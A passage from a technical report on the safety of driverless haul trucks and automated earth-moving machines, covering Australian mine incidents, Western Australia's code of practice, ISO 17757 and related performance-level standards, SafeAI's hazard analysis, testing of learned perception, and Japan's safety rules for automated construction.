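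The other collision happened at Jimblebar in March 2019, when rain moved in quickly and an unloaded truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. On impact, the unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 kilometres an hour and the loaded one at 27. Nobody was hurt. BHP told the regulator that it hadn't applied speed restrictions because the weather had changed so suddenly, according to Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to put adequate controls in place while the investigation continued.

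The operating limits for wet roads failed because they were only a procedure, which had no effect until a person noticed the rain and typed in a lower speed. A driver in the cab slows down on a wet road without thinking about it. A driverless fleet needs a trigger, such as a rain gauge or a measurement of wheel slip, that automatically slows every truck on the ramp. The controller can then lift the restriction after someone has checked the road.

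Water carts can also make roads slippery. In July 2017, a truck going down a ramp at 47 kilometres an hour slid because a water cart had put too much water on the surface. The truck first braked moderately, left its programmed path, then braked as hard as it could and slid into the roadside bank. The engineering analysis found that the truck had operated as designed. Emergency braking is a poor fallback on a slippery surface, so the safe response has to begin earlier, with a lower speed.

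### Supervision from the control room

In each of these failures, either the controller or the people in the pit lacked information that the other had. For example, controllers can't feel that a road is slippery, and workers in the pit can't see that a truck is waiting for a bubble to disappear. They depend on a busy radio to tell each other.

One controller interviewed for a doctoral study looked after about 25 trucks on average, with the help of one builder, and called the work "relentless". Network outages, sliding trucks and breakdowns can happen at the same time. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched an operator receive a second radio call while he was still navigating the software to deal with the first. They also heard of a software error that let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a load into a closed crusher.

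The clearest case of overloaded supervision occurred in May 2019 at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, where a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. A rule prohibited manned machines from working in a bulldozer's active slot, but no collision-avoidance system was running. An excavator operator clearing loose rock moved into one of the slots. The trainee was busy with a fault on a different bulldozer, whose camera pictures filled the main screen. The pictures from the bulldozer working in the excavator's slot were small and off to the side.

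The bulldozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres into the rock face, and kept driving towards its programmed coordinates. It hit the excavator several times. About 14 seconds after the first contact, when the bulldozer had lost traction, its control system shut it down with a fault. The excavator operator was unhurt.

More experience might not have helped the trainee much, because anyone diagnosing a fault on one machine has stopped watching the others. A supervisor can reasonably choose tasks, respond to alarms and decide on restarts, but the system can't depend on continuous watching to keep machines apart. It needs to detect the excavator by itself, and contact with anything unexpected should stop the machine at once. Employers also need to test how many machines one supervisor can handle when a network fault and a breakdown happen at the same time, since 25 trucks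 may look manageable on a quiet shift.

### Pascoe's study and the rate of incidents

Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was by its own account the first evaluation of such incidents at a mine. He compared the causes of safety incidents with the experiences of people who worked alongside the trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers 998 incidents at a mine in Western Australia. The most frequent hazard was driver awareness for manually driven trucks and road conditions, including objects on the road, for driverless trucks.

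The change makes sense because the trucks don't get tired or distracted, but they also can't detect that a road is wet. At Jimblebar, 27 percent of the driverless-truck incidents involved a loss of traction. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also quote a finding by Pascoe and his colleagues that the trucks' fallback when the network dropped out was to stop immediately, which often made them leave their lanes. Some trucks also drove into areas where people were working, because the crew of a light vehicle had forgotten to lock the area in the system. Bulldozers that cleaned up around the excavators had the most incidents, because the trucks' lanes could switch from one side of an excavator to the other without the bulldozer's operator noticing.

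Public figures for incident rates per operating hour come from mining companies and researchers. The regulator's incident summaries describe individual events, and a count of 53 truck incidents can't be converted to a rate without the hours the trucks worked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick give figures from Rio Tinto of about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at autonomous sites, against 2.76 at manual ones. Automation may not explain all of this tenfold difference, because most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, and the manual sites elsewhere could have different roads, training or reporting habits.

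For Jimblebar, the published numbers are hard to reconcile:

| Source | Rate per million hours | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues, averages for financial years 2014 to 2018 | 968 for manual trucks, 866 for driverless trucks | About 11 percent |
| Haight and Burgess-Limerick, whole site over the same years | 590 at the start, 51 at the end | More than 90 percent |

The article's abstract doesn't name the mine, but the years and the research group match. If both rows counted the same incidents over the same hours, the overall rate for the period would be between 866 and 968, but the second row is far lower. The rows presumably use different hours or average the years differently. The larger improvement also compares the end of a period with its beginning, and the mine, which opened in 2013, would probably have become safer with practice anyway. Driverless trucks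 very likely do reduce collisions, because the Rio Tinto figures also show a reduction and fewer people are on the road to be hit, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than "90 percent" suggests.

A mine has to test a software update directly, because near misses, like construction deaths, are too rare for a single mine to judge the update from its own record. At 0.27 near misses per million truck hours, a fleet the size of Roy Hill's would have about one every eight years if each of its 78 trucks worked 6,000 hours a year.

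### Western Australia's code of practice

Western Australia has had a code for these systems since 2015, when the Department of Mines and Petroleum published *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. The code calls for driverless operations to be at least as safe as those with drivers, even when communications fail. It also calls for mines to design systems that fail to a safe state, record and approve every change, and retest machines after repairs and updates. Two of the risks it lists closely match the official reports: an intersection that exists virtually but not on the ground, and restarting a vehicle remotely without adequate knowledge of what is around it. The code appeared after the water-cart collision, but its warning about remote restarts was published four years before the boarding incident, when two workers walked up to the trucks.

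The code also distinguishes dangerous malfunctions from routine ones. A mine must report a truck that starts without the all-clear in place or fails to stop, but not one that fails to start on command. A construction regulator could adopt this distinction almost unchanged to collect evidence on dangerous failures without having to sort through reports of routine ones.

Legally, the code is guidance, so a mine may use another method that gives equivalent or better safety, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. It sets no limit on trucks per controller and no required stopping distances. It also excludes remote operations centres, which is an odd gap because many of the errors involve information passed between the pit and the control room.

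Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining is older than the safety law that now covers mines. In 2022, the state brought mines under the same work health and safety act as other workplaces, according to the government newsletter ThinkSafe (2022). The code's web page, WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, was updated in February 2025 but still refers to the Mines Safety and Inspection Act of 1994. Mine operators must now have a safety management system in place before mining begins, according to Safety Solutions' *WA launches Mine Safety Management System code of practice* (2022). ABLIS's government listing, *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, presents the autonomous mining code as a way to comply with the newer legislation. The code therefore remains in use, but operators have to work out for themselves how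 a document written for the old act fits the new duties. For ordinary roads and traffic plans, they can also use WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, last updated in August 2026.

### What does not carry over to construction sites

Haulage was a good candidate for automation because the trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment. A haul road can stay in place for months, and a mine can survey, mark and release a new one when needed. On a construction site, a trench that is open in the morning may be a road by the afternoon. Each such change could lead to the same error as at Jimblebar, so a contractor needs a faster way to check the software's map against the ground, perhaps a drone survey before each shift and a rule that the machine stops when its sensor readings don't match the map.

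Controlled access is harder for a construction site to copy. A mine can train everyone who enters, fit position units to its vehicles and escort the rest. Construction sites have subcontractors who stay for two days and delivery drivers who have never been there before. Many of these people are on foot, and the haulage systems are built mainly to keep vehicles apart. A position unit in every hard hat would help, but people borrow hats and batteries run out, so the machine still has to detect a person who isn't carrying a working unit.

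The mining record also contains very little evidence about automated digging. In 2023, Haight and Burgess-Limerick did not expect automated excavators in mines soon, and machines with operators in the cab loaded the trucks they studied. A stopped truck keeps its load in the tray, but an excavator can stop with a loaded bucket in the air. Its arm also swings over ground outside any road, so a permission line would have to become a three-dimensional space that changes with each cut.

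Mines can also introduce the technology slowly. After tests at another site, the supplier EACON started with six converted trucks at a gold mine in Western Australia, on the day shift only, with night work to follow, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). A contractor could do the same with an excavator, but a six-week drainage job may be too short to complete the trials.

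## The international standard for driverless earth-moving machines, and one developer's hazard analysis

Western Australia's code of practice applies only in that state, but a working group from there also contributed to an international standard. *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), better known as ISO 17757, sets safety requirements for earth-moving and mining machines that work without an operator. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed the standard after a review in 2024, so the 2019 edition is still current. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

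### What ISO 17757 requires

The standard covers autonomous versions of excavators, bulldozers, rollers, dump trucks and similar machines, along with the systems they rely on, such as radio networks, positioning equipment and barriers. It doesn't cover remote control, which has its own standard. It also excludes single automatic features, such as holding the bucket at a set depth, unless they are part of an autonomous system. A robot that drills ceilings is outside its scope because it doesn't move earth, although ISO notes that many of its provisions can apply to other machines on a worksite.

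ISO sells the full text, but the opening clauses of the first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), are free to read. The 2019 edition that replaced it has the same headings for these clauses, so the requirements are probably similar, though the wording may have changed.

Under the 2017 text, a risk assessment must follow the principles of ISO 12100, and every identified risk must be reduced to an acceptable level. People must be able to stop every machine from a safe distance. An operator supervising machines remotely must have an "all-stop" that halts all of them at once. If the risk assessment shows a need, there must also be a separate device that halts every machine within a set range. After either kind of stop, the machines may move again only when an operator intervenes.

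The 2017 text also includes a safeguard for people who walk up to a machine, as the two operators did in the boarding incident of December 2019. It requires an indication that the machine is in "approach mode", in which it can't move unless someone intervenes on board. Workers who wait for that indication don't have to guess why a truck has stopped.

The clauses on stopping contain no numbers, so they set no maximum delay between the stop command and the start of braking. They recommend only that suppliers document the expected and the longest delay. A contractor needs both figures to plan a site, because a truck at 40 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres in each second of delay.

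The machine must also have an onboard means of stopping, and its control system must be able to brake safely in the conditions the supplier specifies. A supplier could therefore meet the braking requirement by excluding wet roads, and the contractor would then have to stop work when it rains.

ISO's contents list for the 2019 edition also includes terrain maps, perception, task planning, communications, supervision, access to the operating zone, incident recording, commissioning and training. Several of these depend on the contractor, so a well-built excavator doesn't meet the standard by itself. The edition also added a clause on conformity assessment and a form for checking a system against the requirements.

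### Failure rates and performance levels

ISO 17757 refers to other standards for how reliable a safety function has to be. The general one, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions in five performance levels by how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, such as when a valve stays open after the stop command. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way before anyone discovers the fault.

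Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the rates in the middle column below. The right-hand column converts them for a machine that works 2,000 hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5 to 50 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 50 to 167 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 167 to 500 years |
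| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 500 to 5,000 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 5,000 to 50,000 years |

Even with periods this long, a developer with 1,000 excavators at the weak end of level d would expect about two to have a dangerous failure each year.

Engineers can't run a system for 5,000 years to check such a figure, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the components, the amount of redundancy, and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. In one common design, one channel performs the safety function and a second tests it. The test has to run at least 100 times as often as the safety function acts, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. If people walk into an excavator's swing area ten times an hour, the system has to test itself at least every 3.6 seconds.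 Alternatively, it can test itself each time it has to act, as long as it still prevents the hazard.

ISO 19014 adapts the idea to earth-moving machines. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2018) was the first edition of its part 1, which contains the grading method, and ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025) is a draft of the second. The grades again run from a to e, with a "quality measure" below them for systems that need only good ordinary engineering. (The failure rates in the table belong to ISO 13849-1 and show the scale of the grades, but a designer has to check ISO 19014 itself for what each of its grades demands.)

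The analysis in the draft starts with a list of the machine's control systems and the ways each could fail. An excavator's swing could start without a command, for example, or fail to stop. If a failure could injure someone, the analysts score it for severity, exposure and controllability, and use a chart to convert the three scores into a required grade. The highest grade from any scenario applies to the whole system. A protective device added later, such as a person detector, has to meet the grade of the system it protects.

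The draft has two gaps that matter for construction robots. It grades only failures that could injure people, so a function that only protects an existing wall from the bucket needs no grade. It also doesn't apply to machines built before its publication. Several American developers fit their systems to existing excavators and trucks, so the draft, read literally, would not cover many of the machines that now work without an operator.

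### Grading a stop for people near an excavator

Suppose an excavator is digging a trench on a busy site with nobody in the cab, and it has to stop its arm when a person comes within reach. Someone has to define this function before anyone can grade it. DGUV lists what the definition needs under ISO 13849-1, including the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for a restart. The trigger could be a person within 6.4 metres, the distance from the earlier stopping example. The arm would have to start braking within half a second, hold its load if the engine fails, and stay still until someone confirms that the area is clear.

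The severity scale in ISO 19014 runs from S0, an injury that needs only first aid, to S3, a death. A swinging bucket can kill, so the score is S3. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), the draft of part 5, treats contact between 1 and 2 metres above the ground as potentially fatal, and contact below 1 metre as likely to cause at most a permanent injury. The calculation here is more cautious and treats the whole swing as potentially fatal.

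Exposure is the product of three shares of time:

E = A × H × P

A is the share of working time the machine spends on this kind of work, H is the share of that work in which a failure would be hazardous, and P is the share of the hazardous time in which someone is in the danger zone. If the excavator spends 80 percent of its time trenching, A is 80 percent. In part 5's trenching cycle, it swings for half the time, so H is 50 percent. Part 5 gives a P of 20 to 50 percent for busy construction sites, so 30 percent is a reasonable choice. Then E = A × H × P = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12 percent. An E of 10 percent or more gets the highest exposure score, E2.

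Controllability measures whether the operator could still prevent the injury. The analysts consider whether the operator has another control available, would notice the hazard, and would have time to react. An operator in the cab might let go of the lever when the arm moves wrongly. A remote supervisor who needs a second to notice and press a button would usually be too late, so the score is C3 (no controllability). The draft defines controllability by the operator's reactions, so the chance that the victim might jump aside doesn't improve the score.

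The function has the worst score on all three scales, so it needs the highest grade, e. The coarser chart in ISO 13849-1 gives the same result for a hazard that can kill, that people are often exposed to, and that they can hardly avoid.

If a fence keeps people out of the swing area for all but 2 percent of the hazardous time, exposure falls to 0.8 percent, the lowest class. On the chart in ISO 13849-1, rare exposure lowers the required grade from e to d, which allows the electronics to fail ten times as often. The lower grade is valid only while the fence keeps people out, so a contractor who removes it to save time invalidates the grade even if the machine is unchanged.

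The final draft of Part 5, on which ISO voting closed in August 2026, also contains ready-made tables of grades that let a manufacturer skip the analysis for ordinary machines. A developer of driverless excavators could go wrong by using these tables, because they assume an operator with the usual controls within reach. For the swing, they also assume barriers and site rules that keep people out of the danger zone. An excavator with an empty cab and no barriers fits neither assumption, so the draft requires its designer to do a new analysis.

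### SafeAI's analysis of a stop command

Grading is useful only for safety functions that somebody has identified, so developers do a hazard analysis to find out which ones a machine needs. *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* (Brosque and Halder, 2024) contains one for SafeAI, a Californian company that retrofits construction and mining vehicles. The example is a driverless haul truck that a loader with an operator fills at the company's test site. Halder founded and runs SafeAI, and Brosque was a product manager there, so the paper is the company's account of its own work.

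The main method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT. It starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it, whereas many older methods start with a part that breaks and trace the consequences. STPA includes commands that working parts send at the wrong moment, which suits driverless machines because in several of the Australian incidents everything worked as designed.

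SafeAI first set the operating limits. The truck may drive only in a private area with virtual boundaries, between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., on loose gravel and slopes under 15 degrees, at up to 15 miles an hour. Nobody may be in its path while it drives itself. Mud, ice and flooding are outside the limits, but the truck may drive in rain whenever operations with human drivers are allowed. The rain limit is weak because enough rain turns gravel roads muddy.

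The analysis then defines the losses, or unacceptable outcomes. SafeAI counts near misses as losses, so in this example the loss is that the truck nearly collides with an obstacle. The corresponding hazard is that the truck doesn't stop for an obstacle on the haul road.

The next step in STPA is a control structure, a diagram of who or what can command the truck and what information comes back. Brosque and Halder name enough parts to sketch one, though they don't show one themselves. A fleet-management system coordinates the truck's work with the loader. Software on the truck uses the sensor data to command the steering, engine and brakes, and a person with a remote stop can halt the truck. Drawing these connections raises questions that a list of parts would not, such as whether the fleet-management system gets the information that the remote stop has halted the truck, or could send it off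 again.

For each command, the analysts then work out how it could be unsafe. SafeAI's results for "stop for obstacle" are:

| How the command goes wrong | What the truck does |
|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing gives it | It doesn't stop |
| The system gives an unsafe command instead | It accelerates towards the obstacle |
| The command comes at the wrong time | It stops too late and gets too close |
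| The truck carries it out incorrectly | It uses the wrong brake |

Earlier in the paper, Brosque and Halder also list a command that ends too soon or lasts too long, but the table for this example has no column for it. The omission is serious here because a stop that ended too soon nearly injured the two operators boarding trucks in Western Australia. Including it would add a requirement that the truck stay still until someone has confirmed that the road is clear.

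SafeAI derived a first set of requirements from the unsafe commands. The truck has to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles and obstacles. For people on foot, the requirement is only a "safe distance" that depends on the task and the operating limits. Testers can't check that requirement until someone puts a number on it, even though a specific distance matters most for people.

The analysts then looked for causes. They found five in the perception software that could keep a truck from stopping. For example, the software might not check for stationary objects or might fail to register where an object is. Each cause led to a more detailed requirement. The software has to identify objects in the path and register their positions when they are between 80 and 40 metres away. The truck has to begin a normal stop at 20 metres, for instance with its retarder (a device that slows it without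 the friction brakes).

### Checking the distances

These requirements are specific enough for a rough check. Suppose a truck travelling at 15 miles an hour (6.7 metres per second) takes one second to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared. These reaction and braking values are illustrative, not SafeAI's. The truck needs about 18 metres to stop, so if it starts reacting 20 metres from an obstacle, it stops about 2 metres short. That avoids the collision but breaks the earlier rule of keeping 20 metres away, so SafeAI needs to clarify whether the truck must begin to brake at 20 metres or have stopped by then.

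The haul truck needs more room if the obstacle is moving towards it. A pickup truck approaching at the same speed, whose driver doesn't brake, covers another 29 metres while the haul truck is stopping, so the haul truck would have to start reacting when the pickup is about 47 metres away. Detection at 80 metres would be early enough, but the requirement also permits detection at 40 metres, which would be too late.

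Slopes matter even more, because near the 15-degree limit gravity accelerates a truck downhill at about 2.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes slow it in this example. A real truck may have much stronger brakes, but the requirement should still state the slope, load and surface for which the 20 metres apply. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test with an empty truck on level ground.

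### Broken parts and layers of protection

SafeAI uses a second method, failure modes and effects analysis, for hardware. Engineers go through the components one by one and rate how severe a failure would be, how often it is likely to occur and whether the system would detect it. For example, if the truck's computer loses power, the truck could go out of control, so it must detect the loss and stop immediately. Because the computer can't do this without power, the truck needs something like a brake that springs apply unless a constant signal holds them back.

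A third method, layers of protection analysis, checks what remains when one safeguard fails. Brosque and Halder list three layers, which are site procedures, a remote stop and the truck's own perception. They classify all three as engineering controls, but the first two work only if people follow the procedures or press the stop button in time. If perception misses a person, no other layer they list protects that person automatically.

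The layers also have to be independent. Three safeguards that fail in one case out of 10, one out of 10 and one out of 100 all fail together in one case out of 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated. Thick dust, for example, could hide a person from both the truck's sensors and the supervisor. Analysts therefore need to look for conditions that defeat several layers at once before they multiply the failure rates.

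### From requirements to tests

SafeAI follows the V-model, in which developers work down from requirements for the whole vehicle to the design of small software units, and then test upwards from the units to the vehicle. The company documents each requirement with a criterion for passing and links the test results to it. If a developer later replaces the function that registers an object's position, the links show which stopping tests the team has to repeat.

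SafeAI tests its code first. Automatic checks compare every change with coding rules from the car industry, and a reviewer somewhat independent of the work has to approve it. The tests include deliberate faults, such as a false sensor value. A change that fails a check can't enter the production software.

Simulation shows how the parts behave together. SafeAI built a virtual copy of its Californian site from the site's map and ran scenarios for thousands of hours. To test the stop command, engineers can place a simulated obstacle behind a bend, vary the truck's speed and load, and repeat the approach with a vehicle coming the other way. Without risking a truck, they can find encounters for which 40 metres is too short. But they still can't confirm from simulation that the real brakes respond as quickly as the simulated ones.

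Brosque and Halder go straight from simulation to tests with the vehicle. Hardware-in-the-loop testing would be worth adding in between. In this stage, the truck's real computers and brake controllers run while a simulator supplies the sensor signals. It can reveal that a busy computer sends the brake command 300 milliseconds late, which adds 2 metres to the stop at 15 miles an hour. Engineers can also cut the power to a controller or unplug a data cable without the risk of a 50-tonne truck rolling towards someone.

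Trials on a closed site then add real gravel, dust, slopes and brakes. Testers can put a dummy or an old vehicle in the road and measure where the truck stops, first at walking pace and then at increasing speeds. If the truck needs more room to stop on wet gravel than the simulator predicted, the wet-gravel tests it passed in simulation no longer count.

Supervised work is the last stage. SafeAI begins with the tightest operating limits and widens them as the truck passes milestones. Switching the truck to autonomous mode takes several steps, so one person's mistake can't start it, and lights on the truck show which mode it is in. The supervisor's interventions are useful evidence. If the supervisor has to stop the truck because it hasn't reacted to a parked grader, the team should treat this as a failed test, even if the truck hit nothing. A month without intervention is encouraging but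 far too short to establish a low accident rate.

Brosque and Halder don't publish pass rates, measured stopping distances or the failures they found. Their paper is a good model for organising the evidence, but a contractor considering the truck would need to see the evidence itself.

### Learned perception without a specification

The weak point in this chain is the requirement that perception "identify" an object. For conventional software, developers can break a requirement down into testable rules. But a neural network learns to recognise people from labelled images. Nobody has written down what a person looks like in pixels, so there is no detailed specification to compare the network with.

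Some standard software tests are also of little use for neural networks. SafeAI measures branch coverage, the share of the code's branches that the tests have run. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that are the same for every image, so a single picture of an empty road could exercise nearly all of it without testing whether the network detects a crouching surveyor.

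Performance levels don't solve the problem either, because they measure how often a safety function breaks down, and a network can miss a person while every component is working. Suppose people come within reach of an excavator's arm twice an hour and the detector misses one in 10,000 of them, which would be very good. It would still miss someone every 5,000 hours on average. A function that just meets level e has a dangerous failure once in 10 million hours, 2,000 times less often, but that rate doesn't include people missed by a working detector.

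According to DGUV, the software section of ISO 13849-1 from 2023 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. ISO is working on two standards that address this gap for earth-moving machines. The committee draft ISO 6135, *Earth moving machinery*, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It excludes component faults, which ISO 19014 covers. The draft would also apply when someone adapts an existing system to new operating limits, for example when a developer moves an excavator from a quarry to a city street.

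The draft excludes machines that keep learning after development. This limit is sensible because test results apply only to the network that engineers tested, and learning at work changes that network. Retraining by the developer changes it too. A network that gets better at detecting people in rain may start to miss some people it used to detect in sunshine, so the team has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones.

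The other project, ISO 25366 (*Earth-moving machinery*), is a working draft. It would use techniques from human factors, the study of how people perform tasks, to assess systems that replace or assist an operator. One obvious test would compare the detector with a competent operator in the same scenes. This would give developers a benchmark, but an average score could mislead them, because a network might detect distant people better than an operator does and still miss a worker carrying a sheet of plywood, whom any operator would see. The comparison therefore has to include the kinds of mistakes as well as their number.

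Until such standards exist, developers can write a substitute specification that lists combinations of distance, posture, clothing, lighting, dust and objects that partly hide a person, and sets a maximum miss rate for each combination. ISO's contents list for ISO 17757 names four perception failures that tests against this specification should cover: missing an object or detecting it late, detecting one that isn't there, placing it in the wrong position, and misclassifying it. SafeAI's five causes don't include false detections, but a truck that brakes hard for a tumbleweed can slide or surprise the driver behind it.

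By a statistical rule of thumb for rare events, it takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. Five postures, four kinds of lighting and three levels of dust make 60 combinations, so testing all of them to that standard would take about 180,000 approaches. Video frames of the same person don't count separately, because a network that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next. Developers can reduce the work by testing the hardest combinations most, but they have to judge which those are and could easily leave out an important one, as the plywood case shows.

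### A simpler independent safety layer

One proposed answer is to let the network help run the machine but not rely on it to prevent injuries. The separate safety function that cuts the pilot oil would use something much simpler, such as a laser scanner with fixed logic that detects whether anything is inside a protected zone around the arm, without having to recognise a person. It might be required to detect any object at least 20 centimetres wide inside the zone and trigger the stop within half a second. Engineers can test that with a post of the right size and calculate a performance level from the components.

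This works well for a truck on a clear road, where almost any large object is a reason to stop. An excavator is harder because its bucket has to touch the ground and usually works beside a spoil heap and a lorry, so it could never dig if the scanner stopped it for every object. Developers can set the scanner to ignore the places where they expect the heap and the lorry, but it would then miss a person standing there.

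The network should not control which objects the scanner ignores, because the scanner would then no longer be independent of it. If the network misclassified a kneeling worker as part of the spoil heap, the same error would make the scanner ignore the worker too. The network may safely make the machine more cautious, by slowing the arm when it detects someone far away, but it should not be able to switch off the independent stop.

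Slowing the arm greatly reduces the space needed around it. In the earlier example, the bucket moved at 4 metres per second, and the detector had to pick up an approaching person 6.4 metres away. At 1 metre per second, with the same reaction time and braking, 1.8 metres is enough. The protected zone can shrink with the arm's speed, leaving fewer objects inside it, as long as the safety layer measures the speed itself and enforces the limit. Standards for robot arms allow a similar method. The contractor has to accept slower digging whenever people are nearby.

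False stops interrupt work and can also create a hazard. If dust halts the excavator 30 times a day, someone on the site will eventually look for a way to bypass the scanner. As DGUV points out, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function. For an excavator's scanner, this means testing how often it causes false stops in the dust and rain of an ordinary working day, and treating too many as a failed safety test.

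Engineers also need to test independence on the complete machine, because the network's cameras and the safety scanner may share a power supply, a mounting bracket or a computer clock, and a splash of mud can cover both. They should disable each shared item in turn and check that the arm still stops. The scanner should also detect mud on its own window and stop the arm. If it reported an empty zone when it couldn't see, the excavator could keep swinging with no protection.

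## Japan's rules for automated construction works

A detector that misses people is less dangerous if people can't get near the machine. Japan's rules for automated construction follow this idea and divide the site into areas, with automated machines in one and people in another. They appear in 国土交通省's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024), a short document whose title means "Safety rules for automated construction". (国土交通省 is the Japanese name of the land ministry, whose progress document contains the automation levels.)

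Before March 2024, Japan had no rules for automated construction works. An early paper from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism describes how each contractor explained its safety measures to the labour inspectorate and got its agreement before starting. Two ministry officials wrote in 2025 that contractors had to devise these measures from scratch for every site. No benchmark existed for sufficient measures, so negotiations were long and the level of safety varied. Applying the rules for manned machines unchanged could have required excessive measures.

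### Legal weight and Version 2.0

Version 1.0 is guidance. It describes its measures as only standard ones, and a contractor whose site doesn't suit one of them may substitute another that reduces the risk equally. Even the measures marked "must" are therefore replaceable. The document contains no penalties and doesn't specify who judges whether a substitute is equivalent.

That judgement can be difficult, for example when a contractor wants to replace a fence with a laser barrier that stops the machine when someone crosses it. Unlike a fence, the laser doesn't physically keep people out, so the machine has to stop before they reach it. If stopping takes 3 seconds and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the barrier has to stand at least 4.8 metres from anywhere the machine can reach. The contractor needs evidence that the barrier is far enough away and that it works every time.

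The rules can become binding through contracts. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism applies them on its own projects, and its slides from March 2026 refer to including them in specifications. Material from the ministry quotes a government reform council, which found in May 2025 that the Industrial Safety and Health Act of 1972 and its regulations don't define safety duties or operator qualifications for remote and autonomous machines. The council also wanted local labour inspectorates to refer questions to the labour ministry, so that two offices wouldn't give different answers about the same machine.

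The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism has since revised its rules. A draft was on its agenda for a council meeting on 11 March 2025, and the two officials write that the ministry drew up Version 2.0 in fiscal 2024, which ended that month. They say it adds a risk assessment by the machine's manufacturer, alongside the contractor's assessment of the site. They mention no changes to the areas or the machine functions, so the Version 1.0 requirements described below presumably still apply.

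Under the revision, the manufacturer follows the steps of ISO 12100 while designing the machine and tells the contractor which risks remain. For example, an automated dump truck might not be able to stop within its normal distance on wet clay. The contractor can then keep the truck off wet clay or leave it more room to stop. Without this information, the contractor would have to discover the problem on site.

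The revision followed a trial of Version 1.0 on four projects in fiscal 2024. According to slides from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, the contractors said they broadly met its provisions, and the trial showed that the machine's supplier also needs to assess risks. The ministry gathered this information through questionnaires, interviews and some site visits, which are a reasonable way to find out whether rules are workable but don't test whether the machines stop when they should.

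### Unmanned, restricted and manned areas

Automated machines work in the unmanned area, which workers on foot and manned machines normally stay out of. The restricted area surrounds it and is wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly. People normally stay out of this buffer too. The manned area is outside the buffer. People operate ordinary machines there, and automated or remotely controlled machines normally may not enter.

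国土交通省 gives no width for the buffer, so the contractor has to work it out for each machine. Suppose a tracked dump truck leaves its area at 2 metres per second. The system takes one second to notice and apply the brakes, which slow the truck at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 2 metres before braking and 2 more while braking. With another metre for errors in satellite positioning, the buffer has to be 5 metres wide. (These numbers are illustrative.)

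The calculation assumes that the brakes work. If they fail on a slope, the truck could cross any buffer that fits on the site. A bank of earth or a strong fence is safer on a slope, and the rules let the contractor omit the buffer where a barrier or the terrain physically contains the machine. The four trial projects marked their unmanned and restricted areas with barricades. A light barricade shows people where to stop but won't hold back an 11-tonne roller, so it can't replace the buffer.

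Earthworks also require vehicles to cross the boundary, mainly lorries that bring or collect soil. The contractor may set up a transfer zone for them at the edge of the restricted area. A manned machine may work there temporarily once the contractor has reduced the risk to a tolerable level. Nobody may enter on foot, and drivers must stay in their cabs.

The separation between people and automated machines is weakest in the transfer zone, where they work within reach of each other. At the Ishioka tunnel, part of a water-supply project north-east of Tokyo, an automatic excavator loads muddy spoil into lorries with drivers. A driver who stays in the cab can't walk under the bucket, but a bucket that swings too low could crush the cab. A sensible contractor would limit how low the bucket can travel over the lorry, prevent it from swinging until the lorry has parked, and give the driver a stop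 button. Version 1.0 doesn't list such conditions, so the contractor has to set them through its own risk assessment.

The areas move as the work moves, so the contractor has to tell everyone concerned beforehand what will change and when, and people have to be able to recognise the new boundaries. This would have helped the water-cart driver at Jimblebar, who did not know about the new intersection. But Version 1.0 does not explicitly require anyone to compare the boundary in the software with the barricades on the ground. A mistyped boundary like the one that sent a drill rig past a line of cones could therefore go unnoticed until the machine crossed the barricades.

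### Duties of manufacturer, seller, contractor and user

The rules divide the duties among four parties. Take a contractor who rents an automated roller:

- The manufacturer, which can also be an importer, reduces the roller's risks to a tolerable level and supplies information on its sale, maintenance and use. If the contractor or the user asks for an explanation, the manufacturer has to make sure they understand it.
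- The seller, here the rental company, checks this information and passes it on through manuals and warning labels.
- The contractor decides whether the roller suits the site, adds protective measures, maintains the machine and checks that people use it safely.
- The user, who runs the roller, reads the instructions and follows them.

Sellers and contractors may not modify the machine or its software in a way that weakens the manufacturer's protection, unless the manufacturer permits it. For example, a contractor may not raise the roller's speed limit without that permission, because a faster roller needs more distance to stop.

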